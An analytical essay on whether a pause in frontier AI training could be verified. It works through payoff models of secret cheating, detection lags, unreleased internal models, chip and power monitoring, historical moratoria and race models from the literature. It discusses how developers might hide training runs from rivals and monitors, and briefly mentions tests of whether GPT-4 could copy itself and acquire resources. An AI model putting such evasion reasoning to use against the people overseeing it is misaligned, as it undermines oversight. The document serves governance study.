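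How much this matters depends on the numbers. Take the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with 4 a round for a joint pause, 5 for training alone and 2 if both train, and let the game have a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Pausing for as long as the game lasts is worth 40 on average, and an open race is worth 20. Now suppose that one round of secret training has a probability *q* of giving the cheat an unbeatable lead, worth *W* in place of all later rounds. If it fails, the rival finds out and they race. Cheating is then worth

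5 + 0.9[*qW* + 20(1 − *q*)].

If *W* is 100, this exceeds 40 only when *q* is above 24 per cent. If *W* is 1,000, it already does so when *q* is 2 per cent. So a pause is possible in this example, but as the prize grows, a smaller chance of a decisive breach is enough to end it.

A reader of the post replied that the winner might be the AI. A developer that might lose control of its system has little reason to hurry, because it would lose along with everyone else. Suppose a developer that cheats successfully has an even chance of getting 100 or losing control and getting −80. It then gets 10 on average, less than the 20 from an open race, and cheating isn't the better choice at any value of *q*.

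The post's author answered that a pause encourages the most reckless to defect, since they are the least worried about building superintelligence safely. This seems right. A developer that put the chance of losing control at 5 per cent would value the same prize at 91, and would cheat if *q* were above 27 per cent. The 2023 post also raised concerns about who would cheat, though the cheats it described were paranoid rather than overconfident. Either way, a pause depends on the beliefs of the least fearful developer, and the industry's average level of concern may be a poor guide to them.

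The post also argues that because nobody can work out how likely a rival is to cheat in secret, developers should use *minimax regret*, a rule that ignores probabilities. For each option, a developer works out how much worse off it could end up than if it had chosen differently, then picks the option for which that maximum is smaller. The worst case for pausing is that a rival cheats and subordinates everyone else forever. The post assumes the worst case for cheating is getting caught and facing a finite penalty, so cheating is the better choice under this rule.

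But the comparison leaves out the case in which a developer cheats, loses control of its system, and causes a catastrophe that pausing would have prevented. That developer's regret could easily be larger than the regret of one that paused and lost. The post concedes in a footnote that the ranking could be contested if the penalty for cheating were as bad as a nuclear war. A rule that ignores probabilities is a strange basis for calling a pause impossible, because it gives the same answer whether the chance of a secret breach is one in two or one in a million. Even rough estimates of how many laboratories could cheat, and how many of their staff would know, would be a better basis for judging whether a pause could work.

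The post is most persuasive about a late pause. In 2023, six months of secret training past GPT-4 would hardly have given anyone an unbeatable lead, so *q* was close to zero. It rises as systems approach the level at which rivals can no longer catch up, and it rises further if those systems help build their successors. The same reader suggested that states could keep a pause verifiable by not building very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author replied that the danger depends on capability, and that a limit on computing power relies on the two staying linked. The rise of post-training has already weakened that link.

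## How long can secret development stay hidden?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the company's *GPT-4 System Card*, and announced the model on 14 March 2023. The card doesn't give the day in August, so the gap was between six and a half and seven and a half months. Even if training ended on 31 August, the gap was 195 days, longer than the pause that the letter requested, which would have lasted 184 days from 22 March.

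In the earlier example of a developer that puts a value of 5 on training while its rivals pause, cheating was unattractive only if rivals noticed it within four months. A breach that stayed hidden for as long as GPT-4 did would not have been noticed until after the pause ended.

OpenAI did not keep GPT-4 especially secret. It began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022 and eventually used more than 50. By early February 2023, the press was reporting that Microsoft planned to put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft opened the new Bing to testers on 7 February but did not confirm that it ran on GPT-4 until 14 March. Members of the public therefore used the most capable language model on the market for five weeks without being told they were doing so.

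News of GPT-4's existence leaked some weeks before the announcement, but its strength stayed uncertain until then. Even the invited testers didn't know its full strength. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, tested several early versions but not the final one, which OpenAI says was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. A rival that had questioned every tester would still have underestimated the released model.

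The word "finished" is also imprecise. OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4 after August and was still testing the launch version on 10 March. A developer accused of training during a pause could say that it was only improving a finished model, and its rivals would have found little in the 2023 letter to rebut that claim.

### Two events around the letter

Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. Journalists found the filing in mid-April, a few days after reports that he had bought about 10,000 of the processors used to train AI models. He announced the company, by then called xAI, in July, and it introduced its first model, Grok, in November. In xAI's own tests, Grok performed worse than GPT-4.

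Musk broke no promise, because no pause was in force, registering a company is not training a model, and Grok fell below the limit the letter proposed. But other developers could not infer his plans from his signature. Signing put him at little disadvantage, since the pause would have left his new company free to catch up. Outsiders learned of the company in about five weeks, from a public register and a large order for chips, which gives a rough idea of how long someone can build a laboratory unnoticed. A laboratory that is already registered and has its chips leaves neither trace when it starts another training run.

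In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time". This fits what the company did later. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. There is no sign that Altman was hiding anything, but confirmation came thirteen months after his statement, more than twice the length of the proposed pause, and it also came from OpenAI.

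The denial also covered only a model called GPT-5, and OpenAI chooses which model gets that name. Altman told the same audience that the company was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. A rival would have wanted to know whether OpenAI was training anything stronger than GPT-4, and the denial did not settle that.

### What the laboratories hold now

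Anthropic discloses some of the models it doesn't release. In August 2026 it published a risk report describing an internal model called Model 2 that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

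Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Mythos 5 with an internal model, Model 2, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Zvi saw several good reasons to keep such a model internal, including that it might be specialised for the company's work, too dangerous to release, or useful to competitors. He also noted that the report described the company as of 15 July, a month before publication, and he thought a month had become a long time.

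In November, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, supplied more evidence from an eleven-week study of how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's findings and the month each finished training. The next table compares them with GPT-4. The gaps for Models 3 and 4 are upper limits, since Anthropic may have mentioned either one earlier.

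| Model | Training finished | Named in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | 14 weeks at most |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | About 9 weeks at most |

These gaps are much shorter than GPT-4's, but they reflect how soon Anthropic chose to disclose its models. METR also identified a model that has gone unreleased since 2022. Anthropic was slower with Mythos, which alarmed the company more. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's stock-market listing, the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. It announced the model's existence in April, so the public was unaware of it for roughly two months.

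Hiding a model for a few weeks also conceals more progress than it used to. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At about twice the old pace, hiding a model for seven months would conceal roughly what used to be fourteen months of progress.

People who see only the released models can misjudge how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that the public models alone could suggest that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models rules out that explanation. Professional observers had also underestimated the change. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan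 Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

The gap is even wider in what the models can be used for. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Zvi also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers use. That number is plainly a guess, but a company can use more computing power to get more out of a model than its customers can, even when both have the same one.

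METR could tell the public that these models exist, but could say much less about what they are. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold details, but a developer hiding a breach of the pause could also give it.

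OpenAI disclosed an internal model in October 2026 by publishing mathematics manuscripts that the model had produced. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Outsiders could therefore use the manuscripts to establish a minimum for OpenAI's capabilities at the time, at least in mathematics, but they could not tell whether it also had something stronger.

### Unannounced work and broken promises

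None of these companies had promised not to train the models it held back. A commenter on *Against an AI Research Moratorium* distinguished a laboratory that keeps work secret because it is "temporarily in stealth mode" from one that does so because it said it would stop and lied. The first kind of secrecy is ordinary commercial practice. Staff have no moral reason to expose it, and the company expects to tell everyone eventually. Under a pause, some of the people who knew about a hidden training run would also know that the company had lied, which would give them a moral reason to expose it.

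The seven months that OpenAI kept GPT-4 quiet are an uncertain guide to how long a breach of the pause would stay hidden. A developer that was breaking a promise would try harder than OpenAI did to keep its work secret, but some of its staff would be more eager to talk. Which effect would be larger is hard to know and probably depends on what the staff think of the pause.

The earlier estimate of the chance of a leak did not specify a period. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the rest. A secret then has a 78 per cent chance of surviving a six-month pause if 50 people share it, and a 29 per cent chance if 250 do. A company might accept those odds if the prize were large enough. Assuming independence also makes the secret look safer than it is, because one person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so.

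Rivals can also learn about secret development by hiring the staff who worked on it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move from one laboratory to another within weeks. The new employer can then learn that the old one never stopped, even if the researcher shares no documents. (Legal protection for people who report a breach to the authorities, covered in a later section, would help further.) Rivals tend to learn this way that a project exists, but little about how well it works. In November 2023, during the turmoil over Altman's brief dismissal, news reports described an OpenAI project called Q*. Nobody outside the company could tell how good it was until ten months later, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length.

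Rivals may also find out by stealing. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Even when teams had agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players risk nothing by cheating in a game, so they are weak evidence of how often companies would cheat. Theft is also an awkward way to police a pause, because a thief who discovers a breach cannot easily show the evidence to anyone else and may prefer to copy the work.

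### What chips and electricity give away

Training needs equipment that is hard to hide. Another commenter on the 2023 post argued that a large computing cluster is hard to build in secret because others can track what leaves the chip factories and where it goes. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and an order for many thousands of them involves suppliers, shippers, builders and lenders. The discovery of Musk's processors in 2023 is consistent with this argument.

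Power use is harder to disguise. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the company had applied for permits for 15. Thermal images showed that most of them were hot. Outsiders could therefore estimate the site's power use without anyone's permission.

Outside observers could not see what the computers were doing. A pause of the kind proposed in 2023 would have let developers keep serving customers and running smaller experiments, which use the same buildings and often the same chips as the paused work. A data centre would therefore be warm and busy whether or not its owner kept the pause. Evidence about hardware is good for detecting a new developer or an existing one's expansion, but poor for detecting that a developer is using machines it already has for work it promised not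 to do.

Larger training runs are harder to hide. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly GPT-4's scale, would take about 6,400 chips 90 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 9 megawatts. In 2023 that was a large share of what most developers had. On a site that draws 1,000 megawatts it is less than 1 per cent, well within the daily swings in customer demand. A run a hundred times larger would occupy nine-tenths of the site, and customers would notice. Hardware use can therefore reveal a breach of a limit set near today's largest runs, but if the limit stays fixed, it becomes easier to break unseen as data centres grow.

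Raising money from investors leaves a record. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had recently put off training a new model for more than a month. The public essay that made headlines with the same delay came out five weeks later. *Same Song, New Ticker* is scathing about the essay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It nevertheless accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed developer that trained in secret would have to keep the work out of its filings as well as its press releases, or describe it too vaguely to be useful to investors.

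A release after the pause may also expose the secret work. If a developer released a far stronger model a week after the pause ended, rivals would conclude that it had trained the model during the pause, because training takes months. The developer could avoid this by delaying the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for innocent reasons, but it would lose part of what it had gained. Late discovery still deters cheating if the developer has something left to lose by then.

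### Three earlier promises to stop

Governments and scientists have promised to stop dangerous work before. The three cases below differ in what the parties promised, and even more in what outsiders could see.

| | What the parties promised | What outsiders could see | How long a breach stayed hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three governments each declared that they would stop testing | Large explosions, but hardly any preparations | Tests: not at all. Preparations: many months | A Soviet announcement, then the tests |
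| Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention | A binding treaty, with no inspections | Almost nothing | About 14 years before a senior insider defected | An accident, then a defector |
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Leading scientists asked colleagues to hold off | Published results, but not laboratory work | No known breach | |

The first case is the closest to a voluntary pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated in Geneva, though no treaty required them to. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September.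 It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest man-made explosion ever.

The Soviet Union could not have hidden those tests, because explosions in the atmosphere register on instruments thousands of kilometres away and scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. But it had hidden its preparations, which President Kennedy said had been under way in secret for many months. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests began.

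Nothing in an AI training run resembles a nuclear explosion. The closest equivalent is the model's release, which comes after months of hidden training, so the ease of detecting nuclear tests doesn't mean that secret training would be detected. The Soviet head start, however, could be repeated in AI. A developer could fully comply with a pause while it gathered data, tested methods on small models and prepared the code for a very large run, then start that run on the day the pause ended. The 2023 letter would have allowed this. A rival that had moved its engineers to other work would need months to respond.

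The Americans also kept some work secret during the moratorium. Scientists at Los Alamos ran a few dozen experiments in which a little nuclear material underwent fission and released less energy than a pound of explosive. The government decided that these did not count as tests, and the laboratory first described them publicly in 1987, more than a quarter of a century later. Whether this was cheating depends on the moratorium's exact limit, which nobody had written down. A dispute over whether extra post-training counts as training under an AI pause would be similar, and outsiders might learn of it just as late.

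Secrecy lasted longest in the second case. The Soviet Union was an original party to the convention banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it within a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed some 30,000 people and also did genuine pharmaceutical work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions within a year, but some Western scientists found the meat story credible, and nobody could prove it false. The programme's scale became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

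The Soviet programme is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a large staff will expose a breach. If each of those 30,000 people had had a 1 per cent chance per year of telling the West, the secret would have lasted about a day, but it lasted more than fourteen years. Many employees did not know what the work was for. Those who did could not leave the country, change employer or speak to a journalist, and faced severe punishment if they tried. Researchers in California can do all three. The chance of a leak depends much more on that freedom than on headcount, so the Soviet record is a fair warning that a closed state could hide a programme for years, but a poor guide to how long a commercial laboratory in an open country could do so.

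The physical side of the case applies better to AI. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, much as a data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and outsiders can't easily tell which by looking at the building. The long interval between suspicion and proof may be the most relevant part. If a developer cheated, its rivals might well strongly suspect it within months. They would then have to decide whether to abandon the pause on suspicion alone, and the developer would have an innocent explanation ready.

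The Soviet scientists had suspicions too, and for sixteen years at least some of those breaking the treaty thought they were only keeping up with the Americans. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Alibek changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991.

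The third case, which the letter's supporters like to cite, is the pause before the Asilomar conference of 1975 on some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other work with the technique continued, so the halt was narrower than the Future of Life Institute suggests in its FAQ, where it writes that scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at the conference agreed in February 1975 on how to resume most of the experiments safely.

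Nobody is known to have broken the biologists' moratorium. That is encouraging, but someone could have done an experiment secretly, since the work needed only an ordinary laboratory and outsiders had no way to monitor it. Scientists probably complied mainly because they had little to gain from cheating (*v* in the earlier formula was close to zero). Academic biologists are rewarded for publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. The field was also small enough for its leading members to know one another, and there was not yet an industry to buy the results.

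An AI developer can profit from a secret model without publishing anything, by using it to write code or help train the next one. This is the most important difference between the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and a pause on AI, and it weakens Asilomar as a precedent for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can quickly agree on a limit and name the experiments it covers than that competitors would respect one.

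By 1977, official American guidelines had replaced biologists' voluntary pause, and several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. One group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers described this as a misunderstanding and destroyed the material. Rivals and regulators could not see any of this from outside, and the public learned of it only when the journal *Science* reported it in September 1977, at least six months after the experiment.

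## Can more disclosure make a race more dangerous?

Secrecy makes a pause harder to keep, but telling rivals more can also be dangerous. A leader that thinks it is well ahead can take its time over safety. If it learns that a rival is only weeks behind, it may start to cut corners. So a follower that under-reports its progress could make the race safer, at least for a while.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this worry. Developers in the model can choose only how careful to be, and cannot agree to pause or even decide to stop.

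### Trading safety for speed

In the model, *n* developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level.

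A developer gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that ability counts for more than cutting corners.

The table shows the chance of disaster in equilibrium, where *a* = *en* − *e* + 1. The percentages come from applying the formulas to two developers.

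| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)*a*], or *a*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] if *µ* ≥ *a* | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)], plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] if *µ* ≥ *e* | 42% | 67% |

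Complete ignorance is the safest condition. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that can predict a model's performance before they finish training it are no longer so ignorant, so their choice is between the second and third rows of the table.

A developer that knows only its own capability chooses less safety when that capability is low. With two developers and the highest enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability. A leader with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent risk of disaster, however capable its rival is.

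If capabilities are public, the leader responds to the size of its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to compete as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to total safety if its lead is large enough. At the highest enmity, the same leader would choose total safety against a rival with a capability of 0.3, but a safety of 0.1 against a rival at 1.4, which means a 90 per cent risk.

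So disclosure removes the danger when the gap is wide but multiplies it when the gap is narrow. Which effect is larger on average depends on *µ* and enmity (*e*). With two developers, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent if they know only their own capabilities and 9.7 per cent if they also know each other's. Private information is dangerous only when both developers are weak, and as *µ* rises, weak pairs become rare much faster than close races do. But when *e* and *µ* are both low, as in the last column of the table, public information is safer.

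With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, increasing the number of developers from two to five raises the risk under public information from about 10 per cent to 22 per cent, because the top two are more likely to be close together. Under private information, the same increase lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because the best of five developers is less likely to be weak.

Nobody lies in this model, but suppose the follower at 1.4 convinces the leader that it is at 0.3. The leader chooses total safety and scores 0.5. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.9, so the risk of disaster is about 10 per cent instead of 90. But the lie also wins the follower a race it would have lost, so every close follower would want to tell it, and a sensible leader wouldn't believe it. Under-reporting is therefore not a reliable way to make a race safer.

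### When the stronger side can lose

Because the highest score always wins in that model, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version two states compete, and a state whose score is *k* higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

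The race's decisiveness, *m*, determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. If two equally capable states have even chances and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 52 when *m* is 1, to 65 when *m* is 6, and to 99 when *m* is 50. When *m* is low, states mostly don't cut safety because they gain so little from it.

Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But public information is now riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, states that know they are in a close race become much more careful, because a small advantage no longer decides the outcome. The danger under private information falls more slowly as *m* falls, because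 it comes mostly from weak states that cut corners without knowing whether they need to.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, because competitors know how to turn resources into progress. It is hard to say whether decisiveness is high or low among AI developers. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which suggests it is high. But few people foresaw how much post-training would achieve from 2024 onwards, and a laboratory that found such a method first could overtake a stronger competitor.

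Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans built faster rather than giving up. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Accurate information about the wide gap might have prevented much of this buildup. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

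The examples of a narrow gap suggest instead that disclosure can intensify a race. The Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own into orbit within four months. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The cases also show how fast governments built the technology, which is only indirect evidence of how careless they were.

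A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In the model, a weak or moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the paper also found that a wider gap increases the danger when enmity is high.

### Waiting to see the rival stop

During a pause, developers can disclose that they have stopped, as well as how capable they are. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly a developer needs to learn that its rival has stopped. In their model, two companies advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a company that stops can never restart. While either is still advancing, a disaster may at any moment permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they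 have built.

If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the risk of disaster equals the rate at which its own progress raises its profits. At that point, either company can end the race by stopping, because the other will see it and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then delay the news. It arrives at a random time, at a rate *ω*, so the average detection lag is 1/*ω*. The news is never false, but silence is ambiguous, because a rival that seems to be racing may already have stopped. In the version of the model described here, profits follow the formula used earlier for pacing, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a discount rate *r* of 0.1 and a constant hazard λ of 1. The companies are already at the ceiling, so both would be better off stopping immediately. Racing forever is nevertheless an equilibrium when *ω* is below

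*r*α / (λ − α + β) = 1/15,

which is an average lag of 15 units of time. With faster news than that, at least one company stops in every equilibrium, and the other follows when it hears. Each would still rather go second, but waiting gains it less and less as the news speeds up.

So far, faster detection only helps. That can change when each company doubts whether the other is rational. Suppose each believes that its rival is rational with probability *p*, and that otherwise the rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops the "crazy" type. A developer that was certain the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

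Suppose the two companies have agreed to stop today. A company that keeps its word may freeze its technology while a crazy rival continues. It could instead continue in secret until it learns that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. This prolongs the risk of disaster if the news arrives slowly, but the company loses little by waiting if the news arrives quickly.

The next table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows what each plan is worth when *p* is about 8 per cent. The values are multiples of a company's current rate of profit.

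| Plan | *ω* = 0.3 | *ω* = 1 | *ω* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for news that the rival has stopped on that date | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Stop first, while a rational rival races until it hears | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Race forever alongside the rival | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When *ω* is 0.3, keeping the agreement is worth more than waiting, so two rational companies can stop together. When detection improves and *ω* is 1, waiting is worth more, and the agreement fails. If both companies wait, neither ever hears anything and both race. Neither gains by stopping first, because that is worth 1.07 and racing is worth 1.18. When *ω* is 3, stopping first is worth more than racing forever, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

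With this little trust, the agreement breaks down when *ω* passes about 0.43, and stopping becomes possible again when it reaches about 1.79. If a unit of time is a year, those values correspond to average lags of 28 months and 7 months. The new equilibrium differs from the earlier one because one company now stops first and the other follows.

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones, whose boundaries move with *ω*. At an *ω* of 0.5, they work out roughly as follows.

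| Probability that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium races until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational companies may stop at once or race forever, and neither will go first |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay, which limits the chance that both race forever |

In the highest zone, the chance that two rational companies both race forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds that a rival is rational, *p*/(1 − *p*), and ℓ̄ is the odds at the bottom of the zone. If each company thought the other had a 50 per cent chance of being rational, the chance that both race forever would be at most about 4 per cent.

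Faster detection raises the lower boundary because it makes waiting more attractive, and lowers the upper boundary because a company needs less trust to go first. The boundaries meet at a *p* of about 12 per cent. If companies trust each other more than that, better detection never leaves racing as the only equilibrium.

The required level of trust is only 12 per cent because the assumed hazard is so high that a year of racing would carry a 63 per cent chance of disaster. With a hazard of 0.6, the same formulas give a required level of 42 per cent. Developers that think the danger is smaller therefore need to trust each other more before they can be sure that faster detection will help.

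The biggest difference between this model and a voluntary pause is that companies in the model can't restart after they stop. Under a real pause, a developer would risk less by stopping first, because it could resume if nobody followed. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer holds if companies can resume, because threats to resume can support a longer race as well as an earlier stop. In their later model of pacing, where companies can restart, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

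### Inspections that reveal too much

Proving that a developer has stopped may expose much else about it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides can't reach a lasting agreement.

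In the earlier reporting game, a developer did better by reporting honestly only if the chance of detection was at least 83 per cent with a penalty of 2, or 25 per cent with a penalty of 30. Now suppose that the pause is worth 6 to the developer, and that inspections with a detection rate *d* also reveal methods worth 12*d* to its rivals, with the developer losing the same amount. It will then accept inspections only if *d* is at most 50 per cent. With a penalty of 30, any detection rate from 25 to 50 per cent is acceptable to the developer and high enough to make honesty its better choice, but with a penalty of 2, no rate meets both conditions.

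In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The state under suspicion would open itself to inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. So the fear of secret cheating cannot alone explain why arms control is rare, and something must also stop honest states from proving that they are honest.

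Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were never thorough enough to reassure other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Similarly, a developer might stop training during a pause but still look guilty because it refused to open its data centres.

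Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak some of those forces were. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which other countries could count by spying. Most of the superpowers' Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the problem look common, though governments that don't want an agreement also have a reason to blame inspections.

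*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. To check that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The answers could also show how a laboratory organises its most valuable work and which sites serve national security. Even a series of brief reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to someone who combined the reports with satellite images and hiring records.

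Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that make an agreement easier to monitor can also make espionage more effective. Daley adds that a developer has to consider what rivals might learn from stored data with future tools. If it responds by handing over less, its rivals become less certain that it is complying and ask for more. He describes this as a feedback loop that careful design can slow but not break.

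The problem may be milder between companies because they don't plan to invade one another, but a rival could still copy a disclosed training method without openly breaking the pause.

### What rivals learn, and when

If developers disclosed wide gaps in capability and kept quiet about narrow ones, rivals would soon take silence to mean that the race was close, and the danger of a close race would remain. It is therefore hard to calm rivals by revealing wide gaps without sometimes revealing narrow ones.

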